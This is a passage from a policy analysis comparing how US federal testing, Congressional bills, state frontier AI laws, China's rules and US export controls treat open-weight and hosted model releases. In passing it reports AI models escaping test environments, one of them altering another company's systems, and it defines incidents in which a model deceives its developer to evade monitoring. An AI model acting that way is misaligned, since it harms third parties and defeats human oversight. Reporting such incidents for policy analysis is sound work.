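| If the evidence falls short | No stated consequence | Unknown |

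The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the exemption has conditions. It might cover a model that a US developer hosts first and publishes later, or only one whose weights are public from the first day. A developer that hosts first could ask the government, since the order provides for questions about whether a model is covered.

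How much the exemption matters depends on whether the NSA's threshold is fixed or rises with the best closed models. If the NSA fixed it at the level those models reached in June 2026, an open-weight model would reach it between October 2026 and January 2027, based on UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. The developer could publish that model without a government test. If the threshold rises with the best closed models, an open-weight model that stays half a year behind will never reach it, so the exemption will change nothing until an open-weight model catches up, which is when a test would be most useful.

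### The case for the exemption

The White House had no immediate comment on Bloomberg's report, according to NDTV Profit's fuller copy, *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. The public arguments for the exemption mostly support open models in general. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". He also said that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That objection applies to regulating any AI model, so it doesn't explain why a voluntary test should apply to closed models but not to open ones.

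The AI industry had made a fuller case two weeks earlier in an open letter, which Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. More than 200 companies and other organisations signed it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, let customers control their own data and prevent a few companies from dominating the industry.

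The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Hugging Face's experience in July supports the point about defenders. The company turned to GLM-5.2 after frontier models' safeguards blocked its requests for help analysing the attack, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank.

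However, the letter opposes banning open weights and placing "premature restrictions" on them, and a month of voluntary testing is much milder than either. The signatories also praise openness for allowing rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. Testing a model for 30 days would do little harm to defenders, who would receive the same model a month later unless the developer withheld it because of the results. The strongest support for the exemption is the signatories' wish for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A test before release can only predict harm, so it would not meet that standard. But under that standard, as under NTIA's approach, the evidence may arrive only after the weights are public.

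### The case against it

MacCarthy agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea. But he argues that they should not be exempt from risk reviews, because publishing a model's weights is a business choice that doesn't make the model safer.

MacCarthy's main example is Meta. An outside testing company misconfigured the environment for a cybersecurity test of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after it had opened the model to the public through an API. It plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test the new version less rigorously just because people will be able to download it. Ramkumar's sources thought the framework might not cover even Meta's closed models, so the point applies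 more directly to OpenAI, which the framework probably does cover and which also publishes open-weight models.

Supporters of open models can point out that the most serious recent incidents involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. MacCarthy answers that, according to cybersecurity researchers, Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

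A common objection to reviewing open models is that anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, so the reviewer approves a safer model than criminals will use. MacCarthy replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new models. This is only partly convincing, since a host can watch for both and close the accounts involved. A better reply is that the June order provides for tests of capabilities. If a test shows that a model can find and exploit software flaws with its safeguards off, that result still holds after someone removes them.

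MacCarthy accepts that a mandatory review would need a ban on models that fail. Critics say the ban would be unenforceable because published weights spread around the world in minutes. He answers that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would leave dangerous models available to some criminals but unattractive to ordinary users.

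This seems right for a model as large as K3, which few people can run without a cloud company, but it's much less persuasive for a small model that runs on a laptop. MacCarthy admits that US law can't easily reach foreign companies and servers, and he proposes cooperating with China on narrow, shared dangers. He would also make review a condition of US market access for both open and closed models, which he thinks would strengthen Washington's position in talks with China.

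Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing, according to Lau and colleagues. The Straits Times reports that he has called for compulsory government reviews of both open and proprietary models. Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free open models, while Nvidia, a leading supporter of the industry letter, sells chips that people use to run open models.

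### What the bills in Congress would require

Members of Congress have proposed going beyond the voluntary programme, and some of their bills would affect the two forms of release very differently.

| Bill | Last reported step | Hosted release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House on 10 November | NSA review before initial release | The same, if publishing weights counts as release or deployment |
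| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Under negotiation in September, with no published text | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; the government could block unsafe models | Apparently the same, for the most capable models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July | Developer must be able to slow, suspend or shut down the system | Impossible for downloaded copies, if the bill covers them |
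| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in June | Published safety framework, two outside audits a year, incident reports | Apparently the same, for the largest developers |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Apparently advancing in September | No known requirement | Promotion of US open models and warnings about Chinese ones |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House on 1 October | Reports differ on Chinese hosted models | No Chinese open-weight models on federal devices |

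The American AI Security Act comes closest to a compulsory version of the June programme. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it, and the trade publication MeriTalk describes how it would work. Developers of covered models would give the NSA access to each model and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would then have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

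Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September, almost two months before its formal introduction. He said it was "not about stopping AI or stifling innovation" but about deploying AI safely, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

Whether the bill covers open weights depends on what "release" and "deploy" mean in it. Publishing weights clearly counts as release if the term means making a model available to others in any form. But if "deploy" means only running a model for users, a company that publishes weights without hosting the model might not be covered.

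The bill may also not cover an open release that follows a hosted one. It requires review before a model's initial release, or before deployment following a substantial modification. Publishing the weights of a hosted model that has already passed review would be neither an initial release nor a substantial modification. The NSA could still consider the open release if the developer's deployment plans mentioned it, but not if the developer decided on it after the review. The Commerce Department, which would write the detailed regulations, could close this gap by treating the publication of weights as a new release.

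The same review would also affect hosted and open-weight models differently. If the NSA recommended blocking certain cyber requests, a host could add a filter, but an open-weight developer would have to change the model itself or withhold it. If the NSA missed its deadline and discovered a dangerous ability on day 70, only a host could still shut the model down.

The Senate draft would give the government a more direct veto, according to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Officials could block the release of certain models they judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on the testing. The draft would apply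 to models with the most advanced capabilities, so an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier might fall outside it even without an exemption.

The AI Kill Switch Act could be the hardest of these bills for open-weight developers. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers can't do this to downloaded copies that other people run, so if the duty extends to those copies, it would amount to a ban on publishing the most powerful models. The duty would be much lighter if it covered only systems the developer runs itself.

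The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would place duties on companies, so whether a model is hosted or released with open weights may matter less. It includes penalties of up to $1 million a day and would prevent states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. How it applies to altered copies will depend on its definitions. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" among the defined terms, and a company that fine-tunes downloaded weights would need to check whether it counts as either.

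Two bills are mainly about Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill, apparently the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Publicising those risks, which may be real, is not the same as testing models before release.

The China FIREWALL Act regulates the government's use of AI models, not their publication by developers. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5 describes a ban on all Chinese-developed models. If MeriTalk's description is correct, the Act would ban a Chinese model with public weights but not one that is only hosted. That would be odd, because an agency can run open weights on its own servers without sending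 data to China. Under either description, no test result could lift the ban.

### Prospects after the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Senate draft is likely to change, because Thune will lose control of the chamber's agenda and Cruz will lose control of the Commerce Committee. Gottheimer, a Democrat who will be in the House majority, said in mid-November that the next Congress could legislate on subjects including national security and accountability for rogue AI agents.

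Trahan, also a Democrat, was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, is one of three chairs of a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety.

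Lobbying over open weights has continued. On 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance had stressed benefits such as lower costs. A compulsory review could preserve access to every open-weight model that passed. A duty such as the kill switch conflicts more with access, because even a harmless open-weight model would fail it.

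### Rewarding open releases that pass a test

The leading US developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese companies copying their models. To get more American models released openly, the Manhattan Institute proposes that developers using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations.

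The institute wants American developers to win back users. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The institute also considers the Chinese models less safe. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models. That evaluation is old by the standards of the field, and because it measured refusals, it is better evidence about casual misuse than about determined attackers.

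Under this plan, a developer would have to produce more evidence for an open release than the White House reportedly requests today. The requirement would apply only to developers that wanted the antitrust protection, so Moonshot and Z.AI could continue to publish models without meeting it.

The plan's fixed schedule puts pressure on evaluators to approve a model in time, while a developer that would rather keep its weights private has a reason to want the model to fail. Evaluators would therefore need to be independent of the developer, whether it wants a model to pass or fail, and the law would need to specify what happens when a model misses its date. The institute concedes that only a narrow range of models could compete with Chinese ones, be safe enough to publish and pose no threat to the developers' intellectual property.

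## Applying US state frontier AI laws to open-weight releases

The federal testing programme is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open-weight models, but three states have passed binding laws with no such exemption. California's SB 53 is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages in 2027 and 2028. All three require the largest developers to publish a summary of a model's risks when they release it. However, a developer that first hosts a model and later publishes its weights may have to publish the summary only once. Congress could also override the state laws.

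### Which developers the laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. New York rewrote its Act in March to follow California's closely, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes, and Illinois used the same template in July. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who trained such a model, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

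The compute threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Model B from the EU examples falls below it, so these state laws impose no duties for it, whether its developer hosts it or publishes it. California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Some of the strongest open-weight models could fit that description.

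| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement about the company | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year, from 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Transparency report at release | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the start date is disputed |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

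People who download a model and fine-tune it usually have no duties, because California and New York count only the computing power they used themselves. Illinois's slightly different definition seems to mean the same. Companies that only host or build on someone else's model aren't frontier developers in New York either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud company that runs a published model therefore has no duty to report what its customer accounts and logs show, and the original developer, which does have a reporting duty, doesn't have those records.

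### Publishing weights counts as deployment

Several duties begin when a developer deploys a model, which all three laws define as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Any one of the four is enough, so a hosted chatbot qualifies because people can use it. Published weights allow all four, so an open release fits the definition at least as well, even if the developer only posts a file and never runs the model for anyone.

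Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can send weights to an outside testing company without triggering the release duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research to these exceptions. A developer that publishes weights under a research-only licence, but lets anyone download them, would struggle to show that research was the main purpose. A download restricted to approved laboratories is more likely to qualify for the exception. If one of those laboratories leaked the weights, the public would have them without a transparency report.

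### What the developer must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels the developer considers dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its review of the evidence before deciding to deploy. New York requires more detail than the other two states. These duties are the same for open-weight and hosted releases, except that the requirement to explain how the developer protects "unreleased" weights from theft no longer applies to a model once its weights are public.

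The transparency report is due before or at deployment. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a model card and redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety. Illinois requires the summaries to be in a machine-readable format.

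American Legal Blogger gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting in Illinois, but the Act sets that date for the framework and the audit, not for the report. The discrepancy makes little practical difference for a 2027 launch, because California and New York require almost the same report.

None of the laws specifies which tests a developer must run. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer could therefore test a model with all its safeguards on, publish the weights and still comply. But if its framework promises an adversarial fine-tuning test before any open release, skipping the test breaks the law. Because these promises are binding, the framework is the first document to check, but developers also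 have a reason to promise little.

A catastrophic risk must be a risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition also includes a limited test of marginal risk, which lets developers ignore information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". So a developer can discount weapons information in a textbook, but not information available only from Kimi K3 or another AI model. NTIA's approach was more favourable to open releases because it also discounted risks from weights that were already public.

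None of the three laws requires the state to approve a model before release. A developer could report alarming results and release the model anyway if its own framework allowed it. In California, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill had the same limits. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that publishes weights without the basic report faces much less legal risk.

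### Incidents after release

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them without authorisation or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

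The wording is the same for hosted and open-weight releases, but fewer events must be reported once the weights are public. Suppose an attacker uses a modified copy of a model to disable hospital equipment, and one patient dies. If the attacker stole the weights from a host, the host must report the death under the first category. If the weights were published, the licence probably authorised both the access and the modification, so the first category doesn't apply. One death is far below the catastrophic level and the attacker never lost control of the model, so the developer would probably have nothing to report.

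A licence that forbids harmful modifications might change this, because the attacker's changes would then arguably be unauthorised. A developer with such a licence would then have more to report than one that places no limits on use. The laws also don't cover some misuse of hosted models. If the attacker had tricked the hosted version into helping, without accessing or modifying its weights, the first category wouldn't apply. The EU's Code of Practice is broader, since it covers any death in which a model was involved.

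The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on what the developer knows. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can start as soon as the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The three laws also create a way for the public to report incidents, which could be especially useful for downloaded models, since their developers have no logs to check.

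### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent third-party audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

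The duty applies to large frontier developers however they release their models. But the audit covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, so the auditor doesn't have to test the model. An auditor might confirm that a developer fully followed its framework without learning whether someone could remove the model's refusals in a few hours. The audit is also annual and isn't tied to releases, so it could come months after the developer has published the weights.

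### Model C, hosted first and then published

Suppose a company had revenue of $600 million in 2026 and trained Model C with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the compute threshold. It releases Model C as a hosted service across the United States on 1 March 2027 and publishes the same weights on 1 June. The company is a large frontier developer on both dates.

| Evidence | Hosted launch, 1 March | Weights published, 1 June | Difference |
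|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement in New York and Illinois | On file before launch | Still valid unless the details have changed | None |
| Safety framework in California and New York | Published and followed | The same framework applies | The duty to secure Model C's weights ends |
| Transparency report with basic facts | Due by launch | Probably not due again | Possibly no new report |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Due by launch | Probably not due again | Possibly no published assessment of the open release |
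| Summaries of risks from the company's internal use | Normally every three months | The same | None |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | The same | Fewer events count, and the company sees fewer of them |
| Truthful statements about risk | Required | Required | Claims that rely on the host's filters need correcting |
| Illinois framework and audit | From 2028 | From 2028 | None in the wording |

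It is unclear whether the company must file a second transparency report. A report is due when a developer deploys "a new frontier model" or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and on 1 June Model C is three months old and unchanged. The company could argue that it has already filed the report for this model, even if that report covered only the hosted service.

There is a reasonable case against this reading, because publishing the weights is clearly an act of deployment and the framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model. The company should therefore at least look at the evidence again before 1 June, although it may not have to publish what it finds. Updating the report would be safer, because if the March version credits the filters with blocking weapons requests, leaving that claim unqualified on the company's website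 in June could mislead readers about the downloadable model. All three laws prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

In the example, the full report would clearly be due on 1 March if the company published the weights that day without hosting the model first. A report might also be due if the company retrained the model before June to make its refusals harder to remove, because the retrained model might count as a substantially modified version. The law could therefore require more paperwork from a company that strengthens its safeguards before an open release than from one that changes nothing.

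New York could close this gap without a new law. The state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office that can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask for an updated report whenever a developer publishes the weights of a hosted model.

The company also loses some practical options in June. New York's Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A host could try to avoid the Act by developing its model elsewhere and refusing New York customers, but nobody can keep downloaded copies out of New York. From 2028, Illinois requires the company to keep each unredacted audit report for as long as a model is deployed, plus five years. A host can date the end of deployment from the day it shuts the service down, but the Illinois Act doesn't specify whether a model is still deployed while downloaded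 copies remain in circulation.

The laws give the company only a modest financial reason to comply. A $1 million penalty is about 0.17% of the company's revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine for a company of this size would be at least $18 million. If the company's revenue fell to $500 million or less in 2027, it would no longer count as large in 2028, and the Illinois audit would never start.

### What SB 1047 would have required

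In 2024 California almost adopted a much stricter law, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers would have needed, before training, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before release they would have had to assess the risks and apply reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, so a bad enough assessment could have stopped a release.

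The bill dealt directly with what people might do to a model after release. The developer's written protocol had to describe how it would test for dangerous capabilities, and the law firm Pillsbury notes that it also had to address the risk that someone would modify the model to cause critical harm. A developer of open weights probably could not do this convincingly without an adversarial fine-tuning test. The legal blog Inside Global Tech says developers also needed protections against unsafe modifications before training began. Most of these protections would end once the developer published the weights.

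According to Plural Policy, the release ban extended to "covered model derivatives", which included copies of the model and versions that other people had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Those people did not count as developers and had no obligations, so only the original developer had duties for their versions.

Supporters of open models argued that this would burden open developers more than hosts, because a developer that publishes weights would have to predict what thousands of strangers might do with them and could face legal action over a version it had never seen. Critics also feared that the shutdown duty would make open release impossible. Opposition to the bill extended beyond concerns about openness. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google and OpenAI among the opponents alongside Meta, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave the bill cautious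 support.

SB 1047's sponsors had a good answer to objections about its shutdown duty. The duty covered only models and derivatives in the developer's control, so a company that had published its weights would have had to shut down its own copies but not anyone else's. This makes SB 1047 less restrictive of open-weight releases than the federal AI Kill Switch Act would be if that bill extends to downloaded copies.

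The bill excused developers from shutting down other people's copies, but this does less to answer the objection about derivatives, because developers still had to consider the harm those copies might do before publishing the weights. The sponsors could reply that the ban applied only to unreasonable risks, and that a model with no dangerous abilities would pass even after fine-tuning. But a developer whose model was close to posing an unreasonable risk would still have found it difficult to decide whether to release the weights, because it could not test every later modification.

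Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with open weights. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and computing power. He thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

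Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year later. It kept the compute threshold he had criticised, but replaced the cost test with a revenue test and required much less of the developers it covered. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), makes one concession to his criticism by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. The department must take account of views from groups that include the open-source community. It could recommend covering capable open-weight models that fall below 10^26 operations, but the legislature would have to make the change.

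## Why rules often bind hosted services more tightly

The state laws on frontier AI count publishing weights as deployment, but a host can still have more incidents to report than a developer whose model runs on other people's machines. Other rules favour open release more plainly. Some apply only to whoever operates a service, and some explicitly exclude published weights. For example, China's 2023 measures on generative AI regulate services offered to the public, and a US export rule from January 2025 controlled the weights of some closed models but not published weights.

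### Laws that attach to a service

A company that serves the public is easy to regulate because it has an address, customers and a business to lose. Lawmakers therefore often put duties on service operators, which doesn't cover developers that only publish model weights.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Under Article 2, the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China that produces text, images, audio, video or similar content. They do not cover companies, universities or research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service. Under Article 22, supplying a model through an API counts as providing a service.

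Article 17, the main evidence requirement, makes any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Officials read this broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. In practice the provider sends the CAC's provincial office its own safety assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office and then the CAC review the file before launch, so the filing works much like a licence. A company building on a model already on file usually goes through a lighter registration.

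TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published detailed tests for these assessments in February 2024. They cover 31 risks, most of them about a model's output, such as political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 300 questions that it should not answer. To catch models that refuse everything, the tests allow it to refuse no more than 5% of a further 300 harmless questions. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document in November 2025.

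Publishing weights alone probably doesn't trigger these requirements, because the developer hasn't generated anything for the public and Article 2 excludes developers that don't run a public service. Article 22 mentions APIs only as an example, so a regulator could argue that a download is another way to provide a service. But that would be a stretch, since a company that downloads the weights and opens a chatbot is itself a provider and has to file.

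On the more natural reading of the rules, Moonshot's duties for Kimi K3 arose from its hosted service, assuming the service was open to the Chinese public, and publishing the weights eleven days later added no further duties. On that reading, if Moonshot had published the weights without running a service, it would not have owed an assessment.

The 2024 TC260 document affected open-weight developers indirectly. It required anyone building a public service on another company's model to choose one that was on file, so a developer that wanted Chinese businesses to use its weights had a commercial reason to file. The 2025 standard may have changed that requirement. TC260 has since addressed open models more directly, but only with advice. According to Tse and colleagues, it recommends that developers of these models work with open-source communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and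 clarify who is responsible for security.

### Duties that assume continuing control

Many duties make sense only for someone who still controls the model. Under Article 14 of the Chinese measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user and keep records. A developer can retrain its own version of the model, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer.

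Even Tse and colleagues, who set out to cover open models, adapted their framework from a general one for frontier AI. They found that many of its procedures assumed the developer could restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release, and they had to find substitutes for each of these.

Since September 2025, China has also required services that generate content to label it, both visibly and in the file's metadata. As with watermarks, a host can add the label on its own servers, but someone running downloaded weights can leave it out.

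The rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover products that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with the user. The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. It would also have required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A company hosting the service can carry out these duties because it can see the conversation and count its users. Someone who runs the same companion model at home has no provider and so lacks these protections.

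### The exemption for published information

Export law has long exempted published information, partly because controlling it would restrict research and speech and partly because foreigners can already read it. This tradition shaped the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, issued the rule.

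Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips, but it also created the first US export control on model weights. Developers needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. It did not cover published weights, which export law defines as weights available to the public without restrictions on passing them on.

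| What a US developer did with a model above the threshold | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Let foreign customers use it through an API | No new restriction |
| Sent the weights to a Japanese company in Japan | No licence, if the company met security conditions |
| Sent the weights to a Polish company | Licence needed, with refusal as the starting point |
| Sent the weights to a Chinese company | Licence needed, with refusal as the starting point |
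| Published the weights for everyone | No licence |

The Polish company could therefore download weights that the developer would probably not have been allowed to send it privately. A gated download would probably not have counted as publication either, so the more cautious way of sharing weights faced the stricter rule. The rule was stricter for closed models only when their weights were transferred, so a host that kept them on American servers could sell access as before.

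A licence application didn't require tests of whether the model was dangerous. The Bureau wanted to know whether the recipient would protect the weights and whether the weights might end up with a hostile government. It warned that a terrorist group with the weights could have permanent access to everything the model can do, and that a single leak would be hard to contain. Both concerns are greater for weights that anyone can download, so excluding them needed some other justification.

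The Bureau of Industry and Security gave several reasons for regulating open-weight models less tightly. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It thought the benefits of openness outweighed the risks "for now", since small research groups could study safety and small firms could build specialised products, such as translation tools. It also referred to NTIA's 2024 report and promised to keep monitoring the risks.

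Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited burdensome effects on American companies and came with tougher guidance on chips. The exclusion for open weights was not the reason for the rescission.

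The rule's legal status is unclear. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, as of mid-2026 Commerce was not enforcing the rule but had not removed it from the Code of Federal Regulations. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Pillsbury concludes that the diffusion rule remains legally in effect. A company planning to send closed weights abroad should get legal advice on this, but the control does not apply to published weights either way.

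### Foreign copies and existing models

A government can enforce its law on a copy abroad only with another government's help. The Bureau took this into account when it set the diffusion rule's threshold. It left models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations uncontrolled because people around the world already stored their weights and foreign developers offered equivalents. It also expected foreign developers to keep releasing stronger models, which would make controls on models behind the frontier pointless.

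This is a form of marginal-risk reasoning, which the rule extended by also exempting any closed model less capable than the best published one. The security commitment in the EU's Code of Practice has a similar exemption. If training a model as good as the best published one would take 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no licence, even though it was over the basic threshold.

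The same comparison gave companies more room to adapt open models. A company could train a published model further and keep its version private without a licence, provided the extra training used no more than a fixed 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the figure for matching the best published model, whichever was larger. In the example, 25% is 7.5 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the fixed limit.

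Under the exemption, each stronger open release would have loosened the controls on closed models, while published weights would have stayed uncontrolled however capable they were. The Bureau could have written a new rule if it became worried, but the weights that worried it would probably have been public by then.

### Governments want open models of their own

Some exemptions serve industrial policy. Governments hope that foreign companies will build on their country's models, and free weights spread faster than paid services. The White House encouraged American open models in its July 2025 action plan, and China's State Council called for a stronger open-source ecosystem in its AI Plus plan a month later.

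MacCarthy traces the reported exemption of open models from US federal testing in August 2026 partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The campaign opposed export controls on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for Chinese developers allegedly training on the outputs of American closed models. MacCarthy thinks the campaign went beyond that aim by also helping to free open models from safety review.

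In the industry letter published by Nvidia, the companies instead asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also asked it to treat distillation as a normal technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower laws. Shared evaluation tools would help with safety testing, but the letter doesn't propose requiring anyone to use them before publishing weights.

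### Which gaps lawmakers chose

A lighter rule for open weights may be deliberate or an accident of drafting. An accident is easy to correct, but changing a deliberate policy means winning the debate over its merits. The best evidence that the rule is deliberate is an express exclusion with stated reasons. Changes between the draft and the final text are also useful evidence, as is what lawmakers do once the gap is obvious. If the text just doesn't mention open weights, that alone shows very little about what lawmakers intended.

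| Rule | Lighter treatment of open release | Likelier reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule | No licence for published weights | Chosen | Express exclusion, with reasons and an allowance for fine-tuning |
| EU AI Act | Less documentation for some open-source models | Chosen | Express exemption, explained in the recitals |
| White House testing framework | No testing of open models | Chosen | Consistent press reports, though the text is unpublished |
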